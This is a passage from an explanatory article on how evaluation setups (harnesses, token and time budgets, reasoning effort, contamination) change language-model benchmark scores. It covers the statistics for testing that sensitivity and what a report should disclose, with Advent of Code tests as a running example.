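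The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it didn't measure this. It recommends running tests on several days and treating leads under 3 points with suspicion unless the resources are known to match.

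The company that hosts a model can cause failures too. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, ran open models through different hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off replies, and a few replies exceeded the ten-minute limit. After up to three retries, Epoch AI scored the remaining errors as wrong answers to show how much the choice of host can matter. In its regular tests, it normally fixes such errors before reporting a score. If the strict Advent of Code run had allowed a retry after a timeout, the result might have shown whether the server was slow or the model was stuck.

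### Token budgets and reasoning effort

Many tests limit how many tokens a model may read and write instead of how long it may take. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual budget, and let them submit up to 999 answers. On Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets. Repeated submission helped on all five main benchmarks. Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and on a set of expert-level questions.

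Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide some of the progress between generations.

A larger budget helps only if the smaller one was limiting the model. METR (2026) measures a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary estimate barely changed. Extra tokens often go into attempts that fail anyway. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), models wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens in the typical failed run as in the typical successful one.

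Small budgets make very long tasks impossible to complete. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Many coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, which would have ended that run near its start. The regular MirrorCode tests now allow 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Advent of Code puzzles need far less, and most parts in the February 2026 tests took a capable model less than a minute.

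The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, allows 50 submissions per problem and gives partial credit. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 problems to test a small model trained for programming contests. The model averaged 291 points out of 600 with one program per problem, and 468 with 50 submissions in five rounds and the grader's scores after each round. The gold-medal threshold was 438.

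Feedback explains only part of this gain. In each round the harness generated up to 200 programs and selected ten to submit, and the first round scored 361 before any feedback. In a separate test without feedback, taking the best result among 200 programs for each part of a problem gave a score of 461. That is almost as high as the score with feedback, although the contest would not allow 200 submissions.

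Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a reasoning model works before it answers, can also have a large effect. In the *LiveCodeBench Pro* tests, raising it increased o4-mini's rating by more than 300 points. But more effort takes more time. In an informal comparison by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens at its "high" setting and 31,477 at "xhigh". At an illustrative speed of 60 tokens per second, "high" would take about 90 seconds and "xhigh" almost nine minutes. With a 120-second limit, "xhigh" would score zero even if its answer was correct.

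The effort setting sometimes has no effect. Epoch AI found that one host did not receive the correct setting for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester comparing the levels through that host would have wrongly concluded that effort made no difference.

### How much the harness matters

Early results suggested that the harness had a large effect on scores. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI concluded that the harness determined a score as much as the model did. It also reported that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

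Such differences may be partly due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs with the same setup. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that most harness comparisons rely on one run of each combination of model and harness. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result on about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best.

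Some combinations of model and harness were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks. At least part of this loss seems to have occurred because OpenCode did not continue replies that hit the output length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to which harness suits another model.

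Other recent studies find that the model matters more than the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many agent benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was about five times that between the best and worst harnesses. In its most reliable data, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in agents' ability to the model and 14% to the harness. These shares are imprecise, and the harness's could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found no significant advantage for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over its own general-purpose harnesses.

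This doesn't show that the early results were wrong. Epoch AI observed the largest effects on weaker models, and a badly connected harness can greatly lower any score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Upgrades can also change several things at once, as the ReScript runs did. In February 2026, Epoch AI changed the harness, the test environments and the token limits together, and it reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly. That increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

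The harness often affects token use more than it affects the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with little difference in accuracy. If the budget is generous, a less efficient harness only makes the test more expensive, but a tight token or time limit can keep the model from solving tasks it would otherwise have solved.

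## Measuring how much the setup changes the score

Many of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. The third ReScript run added a language guide, more time and an extra retry, and the 2024 repeat of the Motte experiment had a new prompt, new models and new puzzles. A sensitivity test changes only the setup and repeats each measurement often enough to distinguish the effect of the change from luck.

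### What sensitivity is

Suppose a tester compares setups A and B on *n* puzzles. Let *p*ᵢ(A) be the chance that the model solves puzzle *i* in one run under A, and *p*ᵢ(B) the chance under B. The sensitivity of the score to this change is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,p_i(B) - p_i(A)\,\right]$$

If B is the best setup anyone has found, *S* is the elicitation gap of A.

A tester can't observe these chances directly, because one run gives only a success or a failure on each puzzle. The measured difference between two scores is therefore *S* plus run-to-run noise, the part that would change if the tester repeated both runs with nothing altered. Difficulty and contamination shift a puzzle's chances under both setups, so their effects largely cancel when A and B use the same puzzles, but not when A uses one year's puzzles and B uses another's.

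*S* can be zero even if the model reacts strongly to the setup. A new prompt might raise the chance of solving one puzzle from 20% to 80% and lower it on another from 80% to 20%. To detect this, a tester can average the absolute differences. That average needs a baseline, because noise no longer cancels and makes it positive even for two identical setups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

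### Holding everything else still

The model version has to stay the same when the setup changes. In *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, ChatGPT Plus solved three days that GPT-4o had not finished through the API. But Zikmund, who ran ChatGPT Plus, also used the reasoning model o1 where possible. Although Zikmund saw no sign that o1 made a difference, the three extra days can't be attributed to the setup alone.

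Each factor's label also has to describe it accurately. Claude's code interpreter in that test ran only JavaScript, and Claude often started writing Python for it. A table column headed "interpreter" would not have shown this.

Each combination of settings, or *cell*, needs several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical runs on 500 tasks had standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points, even at a sampling temperature of 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

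Noise is much larger on a small set of puzzles. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 24 puzzles, the standard deviation of its score is about 10 percentage points. Noise also differs between models. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 three times each on web programming tasks. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Fable 5 and about 0.025 for the other two. A noise estimate from one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

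The number of runs needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on those 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Alternating runs between the setups is also sensible, so that a slow server affects both.

### A small crossed design

Take three factors from the earlier sections: the prompt (fixed or conversational), a code interpreter (off or on), and an instruction to check the program against the worked example (absent or present). Crossing them gives eight cells. With 24 puzzles and five runs per cell, the test needs 960 attempts. These invented results show what it might find:

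| Prompt | Instruction to use the example | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absent | 40% | 50% |
| Fixed | Present | 40% | 70% |
| Conversational | Absent | 46% | 56% |
| Conversational | Present | 46% | 76% |

The conversational prompt adds 6 points in every setup. The instruction to check the program adds 20 points with an interpreter and nothing without one, presumably because a model can't check its program well if it can't run it. This is an *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Its size is the difference between the two effects, 20 − 0 = 20 points. The instruction's average effect is 10 points, which is wrong for setups both with and without an interpreter.

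A tester who changed one factor at a time from the top-left cell would find gains of 6 points for the prompt, 10 for the interpreter and 0 for the instruction. They would expect a score of 56% with all three together, but the actual score is 76%. They would probably also drop the instruction as useless.

Changing one factor at a time needs only four cells and is enough to answer a question about one particular change. For the same number of attempts, though, the crossed design measures each average effect more precisely, because every comparison uses all 960 attempts. Interactions are harder to measure, and a small test can easily miss one, because the standard error of the 20-point interaction would be twice that of an average effect.

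Picking the best setup after seeing the scores also tends to overstate its performance. If all eight setups were equally good, with noise of about 5 points each, the highest score would still be about 7 points too high on average. An elicitation gap measured this way is too large unless the tester runs the winning setup again and uses only the new results.

Real interactions can be larger than the invented one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored Qwen3-14B on the same multiple-choice questions in four ways. Three results were within 2 points of each other. The fourth method gave 21.1%, close to guessing, because it read the probability of an answer letter at a position that didn't suit the prompt's chat format. That method can be valid with a prompt that matches it.

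The same setup can also raise one model's score and lower another's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three harnesses, using questions about safety instead of code. One harness split each question among several copies of the model. On questions that measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results across the whole study, despite these large effects on particular models and questions.

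### A paired comparison on 24 puzzles

Suppose a tester runs a model once under setup A and once under setup B on the first parts of 24 different days. The model solves 12 with A and 17 with B, a gap of 21 percentage points.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 11 | 1 |
| A fails | 6 | 6 |

The 17 puzzles on which the setups agree can't show which is better. That leaves 7, of which B wins 6. If the setups were equally good, each of the 7 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1, in either direction, is

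$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{7}{0}+\binom{7}{1}}{2^7} = \frac{16}{128} = 0.125$$

So luck alone would produce such a split in one test in eight. B may well be better, but the test is too small to establish it, and the 21-point gap is inconclusive. To meet the usual standard of *p* < 0.05, B would have had to win all 7 disagreements. This exact test is slightly cautious with so few disagreements, but a common correction for that still gives 0.07.

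Standard error bars would have led to a different conclusion. Miller recommends computing the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences, which here is 10.4 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 41 points and just excludes zero, so a tester could report B's lead as significant. But this method relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations, and this test has only 24. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian or other small-sample methods.

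Pairing is still the right approach. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares an unpaired test to giving two students exams from different years, one of which may be easier. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs.

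Miller gives a formula for planning how large a test has to be. With 198 questions and some plausible assumptions about their difficulty, running each model once is enough to detect a difference of 13.2 points four times out of five, and running each ten times is enough to detect 7.5 points. With 24 puzzles and the same assumptions, the difference has to be 38 points with one run, or 22 points with ten, to be detected as often. Advent of Code is therefore poorly suited to measuring small differences between setups if the aim is to generalise to other puzzles.

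*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which concerns only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which concerns all similar questions. If the tester claims only that B has higher benchmark accuracy on these 24 puzzles, the choice of puzzles adds no uncertainty, and ten runs can detect a difference of about 10 points.

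The example used one part from each day, rather than both parts from 12 days, because the results for the two parts of a day aren't independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a standard correction for this, the *design effect* 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With two parts per day and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, so 24 parts carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. The effect can be much larger. Qiu found that the score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from 10. A tester who uses both parts can treat the day as the unit and compare the stars earned on each day.

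### Why retrying only the failures misleads

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each puzzle on every run, and it fails ten puzzles on its first run. The tester rewrites the prompt and retries those ten, and the model solves four. With the old prompt, it would also have solved about four on a retry, so the result doesn't show that the new prompt helped. Even with the old prompt, it would solve six or more about one time in six.

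The same mistake can also bias the comparison in the other direction. If a tester retried only the successes and changed nothing, about 60% of them would fail, and the tester might conclude that the second run was worse.

A model isn't equally likely to solve every real puzzle, so the number of failures a rerun should recover depends on how many of the failed puzzles the model sometimes solves. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times in an unchanged setup on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. If it passes each of those 16 about half the time, a typical run fails about nine cases, and running it again would recover about four of them.

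SnapDragon's retries of GPT-4 had this flaw, and so did the rewording experiment by Akli and colleagues. The remedy that needs the fewest runs is to retry the failures under the old setup as well and compare the two recovery rates. This shows whether the new setup helps on puzzles the model failed under the old one. Running every puzzle under both setups also shows whether the new setup makes the model fail puzzles it used to solve.

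### Puzzles that differ between years

GPT-4o's lead in 2024 over GPT-4's results in 2023 is probably partly due to easier puzzles. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* counts the days, excluding day 25, on which the global leaderboard filled in under ten minutes. It found 2 such days in each of 2018 and 2019, 6 in 2023, and 13 in 2024, the most in any year from 2017 on.

This is decent evidence that the year matters, but it only roughly measures how much. The leaderboard recorded the speed of the fastest people, who may take longer on a long, simple puzzle than on a short, tricky one. Some of them may also have been using AI by 2024, which would make the puzzles look easier than they were. The tester suspected this and suggested that serious competitors be required to livestream their work.

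The puzzles that are hard for models may also differ from those that are hard for people. NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond's science questions from 22 models' answers, and its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. In the 2024 puzzles, day 9 seemed no harder to the tester than day 8, yet the leaderboard took twice as long to fill. GPT-4o failed day 9, and Claude's solution was so inefficient that it would have run for hours on a slightly longer input.

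Such comparisons can be misleading. The same tester reported that GPT-3.5 solved three full days in 2022 and GPT-4 solved two in 2023, which makes the newer model look worse. Running GPT-4 on the 2022 puzzles would have removed the difference in difficulty, but the tester pointed out that GPT-4's training data contained many copies of the 2022 solutions. Testers comparing results across years often have to choose between unequal difficulty and contamination.

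Comparing setups on the same puzzles avoids this choice. Difficulty still limits what the comparison can detect, because a puzzle that the model always solves or never solves shows no difference between setups. The most useful puzzles are those the model solves some of the time. A tester should pick them using separate runs, because choosing them by their results in the experiment itself would bring back the problem with selective retries.

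### Memory of old puzzles

Haller and colleagues could not tell whether a solution came from reasoning or recall when the model had seen old Advent of Code puzzles in training. Recall raises the score under every setup, but not necessarily by the same amount. For example, the 2024 prompt on The Motte opened with "Are you familiar with Advent of Code?" On an old puzzle, though not on a new one, that question might remind the model of a published solution and make the prompt seem more effective than it is.

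Controlled rewriting can reveal this kind of recall. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) changed the names, story and examples of 342 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the underlying task. People checked the rewrites, and programs that solved the originals also solved the new versions. Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the rewritten problems in both test periods, September 2024 to January 2025 and January to April 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse only on the older set, which was more likely to be in its training data. General sensitivity to wording would not easily explain why its score dropped on only one set. A tester who saw only the drop, without the comparison by date, might have attributed all of it to wording.

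Another test for leaked answers is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ended, but a drop in scores isn't enough to show leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five models on forecasting questions that were all settled after the models' training data ended. Four did better on the earlier questions, even though they could not have memorised the answers. Training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later periods, and the resulting drop in scores can be mistaken for a sign of leaked answers.

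Their remedy is to look for a sudden change in a model's score at the date when its training data ends. Skill and difficulty should change gradually around that date, but the model cannot have memorized problems published after it. On LiveCodeBench's dated problems, they also subtracted the scores of later models, which removes changes in difficulty that affect all models alike. GPT-4o's advantage over the later models dropped by 9 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a significant change at the other's cutoff or at any other date tested.

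Nine points would be about two puzzles out of 24. The estimate applies only to problems from around the cutoff, so it can't be used as a general correction. Advent of Code also comes out only once a year, which is too infrequent for this method. The cutoffs do rule out direct recall as an explanation for how well these two models did on the December 2024 puzzles.

Memory can also lower a score. Too much exposure to the familiar games would explain the poker and Sokoban errors, but nobody tested this. Leaked solutions don't explain them, since both puzzles were new. A tester could replace the cards in the poker-like puzzle with coloured stones and keep the ranking rule. If the model then followed the rule, the familiar theme was the cause, but if it still failed, the rule itself was probably too hard.

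Memory can therefore raise a model's score on an old puzzle and lower it on a new one that resembles older material. Anyone who compares scores between years and treats contamination only as an unfair advantage will miss the second effect.

### Splitting the variation into parts

With several runs on each puzzle, a tester can work out where the variation in the results comes from. Wang divides the total variance into two parts:

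$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Data variance comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance comes from different answers to the same question. In the earlier example, the model has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average chance is 0.3, so the total variance of a single result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Of this, 0.09 is data variance and 0.12 is prediction variance. The tester can shrink the prediction variance by averaging over more runs, but this doesn't reduce the data variance.

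A *mixed model*, a standard statistical method, can split the variation further into shares for puzzles, prompts, models and their interactions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied one to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and everything involving prompt wording accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

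That small share doesn't apply to the setups used to test coding models. Messing's prompts all kept the same answer format and amount of reasoning, and none involved code. A different harness counts as a different prompt in this calculation, so the share could be much larger in a similar study of coding agents.

Messing and Wang reach different conclusions about repeated runs because they address different questions. For estimating one model's score on a large subject, new questions are the best use of the budget. On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better use of the same budget. Wang found that averaging over runs greatly sharpens a comparison. When two setups are tested on the same puzzles, most of the difficulty cancels, leaving the noise between runs. A sensitivity test on Advent of Code is a comparison of this kind,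 and there are few puzzles to add, so repeated runs are a good use of the budget.

One run per cell isn't enough for a mixed model either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that the noise level can't be calculated from such a design, and uses three runs per cell instead. With only one run, if the coding model solves a puzzle only when it has both the conversational prompt and the interpreter, the combination may suit that puzzle, or the model may have succeeded by chance.

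### Many prompts and many scoring rules

Repeating a run shows only how stable the result is under one prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about language models that rate text, where agreement between runs generalises only to the prompt and model used. To make a claim about conversational prompts in general, a tester needs several of them, written before seeing any results, and should treat them as a sample. An experiment with one prompt of each kind can only show a difference between those two prompts.

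*AlienBench* (2026), which measures how unusual a model's writing is, tested five rewordings of its prompt and found that scores shifted and rankings were only partly preserved. It concludes that everyone should use the original wording exactly. This makes scores comparable, but the ranking then depends on that one prompt.

Testers should vary the scoring rules too, which is easier because they can re-score old runs. A *specification curve*, closely related to *multiverse analysis*, computes the result under every reasonable combination of choices and shows all the results in order. Gringras listed 29 choices that could have affected the study's findings. The main curve covered 18 combinations of benchmark, model and treatment of unreadable answers, and a wider one covered 384. Detecting refusals by keywords, instead of having a language model judge them, would have created, reversed or exaggerated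 four of five exploratory findings.

For Advent of Code, the choices include whether to count solutions that needed hints, a corrected typo or a prompt revised halfway through. In jackpal's test of Gemini 1206, counting solutions that needed hints raises the score from 59% to 90%. If B beats A under nearly every combination of choices, the conclusion doesn't depend on which ones the tester prefers. A curve cannot correct a flaw that all the combinations share, such as the model having memorised the puzzles.

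Comparing many setups also makes false positives more likely. Eight cells make 28 pairs, and even if all the setups were equally good, about one or two pairs would differ "significantly" at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of systems and corrects for the number of comparisons. With this correction, a difference must be larger to count as significant, and a test with only 24 puzzles already has trouble detecting differences. It is better to choose one or two comparisons before the first run and treat any other differences as ideas to test in the next experiment.

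## Reporting a score that depends on the setup

A reader can't tell from a score of "14 out of 24" whether the model misunderstood ten puzzles, ran out of time on them or never saw the data it needed. The reader needs a description of the setup to work that out. Testers know their setup so well that they easily forget how little of it the score shows.

### What to disclose

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
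|---|---|
| Exact model version, test date and hosting company | Readers compare two different models that share a name |
| Full prompts, including the harness's own instructions | Nobody notices a handicap, such as Scott Logic's order to return only code |
| Tools, harness version and effort level | A model that wasn't able to run code looks like one that can't debug |
| Access to the puzzle input and examples | A puzzle that needs the input, such as day 17 of 2024, counts as a failure of reasoning |
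| Number of attempts, and what the model saw between them | Readers compare one try with the best of five |
| Time, token and memory limits | A slow model looks like an incapable one |
| Human help | The model gets credit for the tester's ideas |
| Scoring rule | Readers take 27 lost points for 27 failures, when elimination turned 3 failures into 27 |
| Number of runs | A lucky run looks like an improvement |
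| Setups tried and discarded | Readers can't tell how hard the tester searched, or how much the winner owes to luck |
| Transcripts of failures | A broken test looks like a weak model |

A model's name is not enough to identify it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice. Services that route requests to several hosts may also supply differently compressed copies under one name. Reporting the test date and the host at least gives later readers a way to investigate a discrepancy.

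The harness's instructions matter because they can conflict with the tester's. In one benchmark from the same study, the tester's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the harness's were to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark scored the explanation as a wrong answer.

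Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search agents' transcripts from three benchmarks for problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, but a tester can't tell without reading the transcripts. Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. The team found that one harness had real test questions among its worked examples, but only after paying for the runs.

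Transcripts of Advent of Code tests are awkward to publish because they contain puzzle text, which Wastl asks people not to copy. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the study's public website, encrypts its transcripts to keep them out of training data. Anyone with the key can still read the text, so an Advent of Code tester would do better to remove the puzzles and publish the model's programs, messages and results.

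### Three claims and the evidence for each

A complete record of one run is enough to support a claim such as "it solved 14 of 24 under this setup." To say that the model usually solves about 14, the tester needs several runs.

To report that "the best of these four setups solved 19 of 24", an evaluator needs results from all four setups on the same puzzles, including the ones that did poorly. The score is a minimum for what the model can do, because another setup might do better.

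"We found no setup within this budget in which the model succeeded" describes the result of a search. To support it, a report needs a list of the setups, the hours and tokens spent on them, and transcripts that rule out trivial causes such as a cut-off reply. The claim has to include the budget because otherwise readers can't tell whether the search lasted ten minutes or a month.

None of this evidence proves that the model *cannot* do the task. A single result covers only one setup, another setup might beat the best score found, and a failed search covers only what the testers thought of. A thorough search can still make it very likely that the model can't do the task, as in the earlier calculation with ten setups. The testers can then add a judgement, such as "we doubt that modest further effort would change this", and give their reasons.

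A change of harness overturned one of the Princeton team's own results. The team had published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. About a week later, it reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Nicholas Carlini had gotten a much higher score with a harness based on Claude Code. The model scored 77.8% in that harness, or 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand, so the first score was not the model's limit.

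The new harness did not raise every model's score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in the team's older harness but 42.2% in the new one, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. A tester who compared the two harnesses on that model would have had good reason to keep the old one.

Even within one setup, a few failures leave room for a fair chance of success. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate up to

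$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 63% after three failures, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. The tries in the 2023 test on The Motte were not independent, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. But three failed tries at a puzzle are weak evidence, even about the setup in which they happened.

### A default score, a best score or a range

A tester with results from several setups has to decide which number goes in the headline.

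A default score comes from a setup fixed in advance, ideally one that an ordinary user would have. It takes little effort to produce and measures what most users want to know. Choosing the default is hard, because the same instructions can suit one model and handicap another.

A best score is more useful for judging capability, especially when underestimating a model could be dangerous. It depends on how hard the tester searched for it, so comparing two models' best scores is fair only if the searches were similar. *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes a coding benchmark from the software company Cognition, reports a score of this kind. Cognition runs each model five times at every available effort level, averages the five results, and reports the level with the highest average. Averaging reduces the role of luck, but a model with more effort levels still has more chances to get a high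 score.

A range of scores shows how sensitive the model is to the setup. However, adding a silly setup can lower the bottom of the range, and adding more setups of any kind tends to raise the top, so the width partly reflects how many setups the tester tried. Testers should at least name the setup that produced each end of the range.

For most tests, it is probably best to report a default score and a tuned score, with every other setup in a table. The tuned score should come from puzzles that weren't used for tuning. Rerunning the winning setup on the same puzzles corrects for a lucky run, but not for having tuned the setup to those puzzles. For instance, jackpal added advice to use networkx to Gemini 1206's system prompt because of day 23, and that advice would help on every rerun of day 23.

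NAAIMES considers tuning on the test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. That would leave only 5 to 7 of 24 puzzles for the final score, too few to reveal much about a model's ability.

NAAIMES treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, and the number of items usually matters more. An Advent of Code tester can tune on an earlier year's puzzles and keep the whole new event for the final score. If the model remembers the old puzzles, the tester may pick the wrong setup, but remembering them can't inflate the score on the new ones.

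### Rewriting the 2023 conclusion

*ChatGPT vs Advent of Code* is better documented than many informal tests. The tester gave the prompts word for word, along with the time limit, the stopping rule, Zikmund's hints and the results for each day. The write-up doesn't identify the version of GPT-4 or the settings of the command-line program that sent the prompts. It also gives the failure limit as 3 in one place and "3~4" in another. These gaps are fairly small, and the main problem is that the conclusion about "completely non-existent" debugging skills went well beyond the evidence. A version that stays within it could read:

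In December 2023, GPT-4 solved 7 of the 17 puzzle parts it attempted on days 1 to 12 of Advent of Code, using OpenAI's API without a code interpreter. The prompts included the puzzle text and its example, but left out most of the story and the puzzle input. The tester ran each program for up to 15 minutes, fixed trivial syntax mistakes, and gave up on a part after three or four failures. The tester sent back the error message when a program crashed, and asked for debug output in one standard sentence when the answer was wrong. The tester's impression was that GPT-4 never used this output to find a fault, and usually rewrote whole functions or the entire program. The tester did not count the rewrites, and used only one set of prompts. In ChatGPT Plus, with a code interpreter and the puzzle input, GPT-4 solved two of the days it failed through the API.

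This keeps nearly everything the tester observed but leaves out the claim that GPT-4 had no "world model", which the test didn't measure. After SnapDragon's reply, the tester could have added that GPT-4 corrected its own mistakes on two of the failed puzzles when another user gave it more freedom.

The rewritten version is longer and duller than the original, and fewer people would have repeated it. A true version short enough for a headline could say that GPT-4 "didn't debug when I asked it to, in the one way I tried".

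### A sample report

Suppose a tester runs a model on the first part of the puzzles from 24 days, five times in each of four setups. Each setup adds one thing to the previous one.

| Setup | Average solved, of 24 | Lowest and highest run | Puzzles never solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed prompt, no code interpreter | 10.0 (42%) | 8 and 12 | 9 | $0.40 |
| B: A plus a code interpreter (the default) | 12.4 (52%) | 11 and 14 | 7 | $1.10 |
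| C: B plus an instruction to check the example (chosen in advance) | 16.8 (70%) | 15 and 18 | 3 | $1.30 |
| D: C plus permission to open the puzzle input | 17.4 (73%) | 16 and 19 | 3 | $2.00 |

The text with the table could read:

> We tested Model M (version of November 3, medium effort) from December 13 to 16. It had one scored answer per puzzle, ten minutes and 200,000 tokens, and no human help. With the default tools (B), it solved 12.4 puzzles per run. We had chosen setup C beforehand using 12 puzzles from an earlier year, on which we also tried and dropped three other prompts. In C, the model solved 16.8 puzzles per run. It did better in C than in B on 12 puzzles and worse on one, which is unlikely to be luck. It did better in D than in C on five puzzles and worse on three, which could easily be luck. It failed two puzzles in all 20 attempts across the four setups, and we did not try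 other setups on these two. On one, every program was too slow, and on the other, the model misread the same rule each time. The appendix contains our prompts, the results for each puzzle and the failed transcripts, without puzzle texts.

The tuned score is 16.8 even though D did slightly better, because the tester had already committed to C. B and C differ only in the instruction to check the example, so the 18-point gain is an estimate of that instruction's effect when the model can run code.

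### Published standards

NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft and covers elicitation in more detail. Testers should record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, as well as the settings they discarded. They should also keep full logs and read the transcripts of failed runs. For tests of agents, NAAIMES refers readers to other guidance, including a 2025 checklist by Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist also covers whether the tasks and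 the marking are sound, which matters because even a carefully reported score is of little use if the marking accepts wrong answers.

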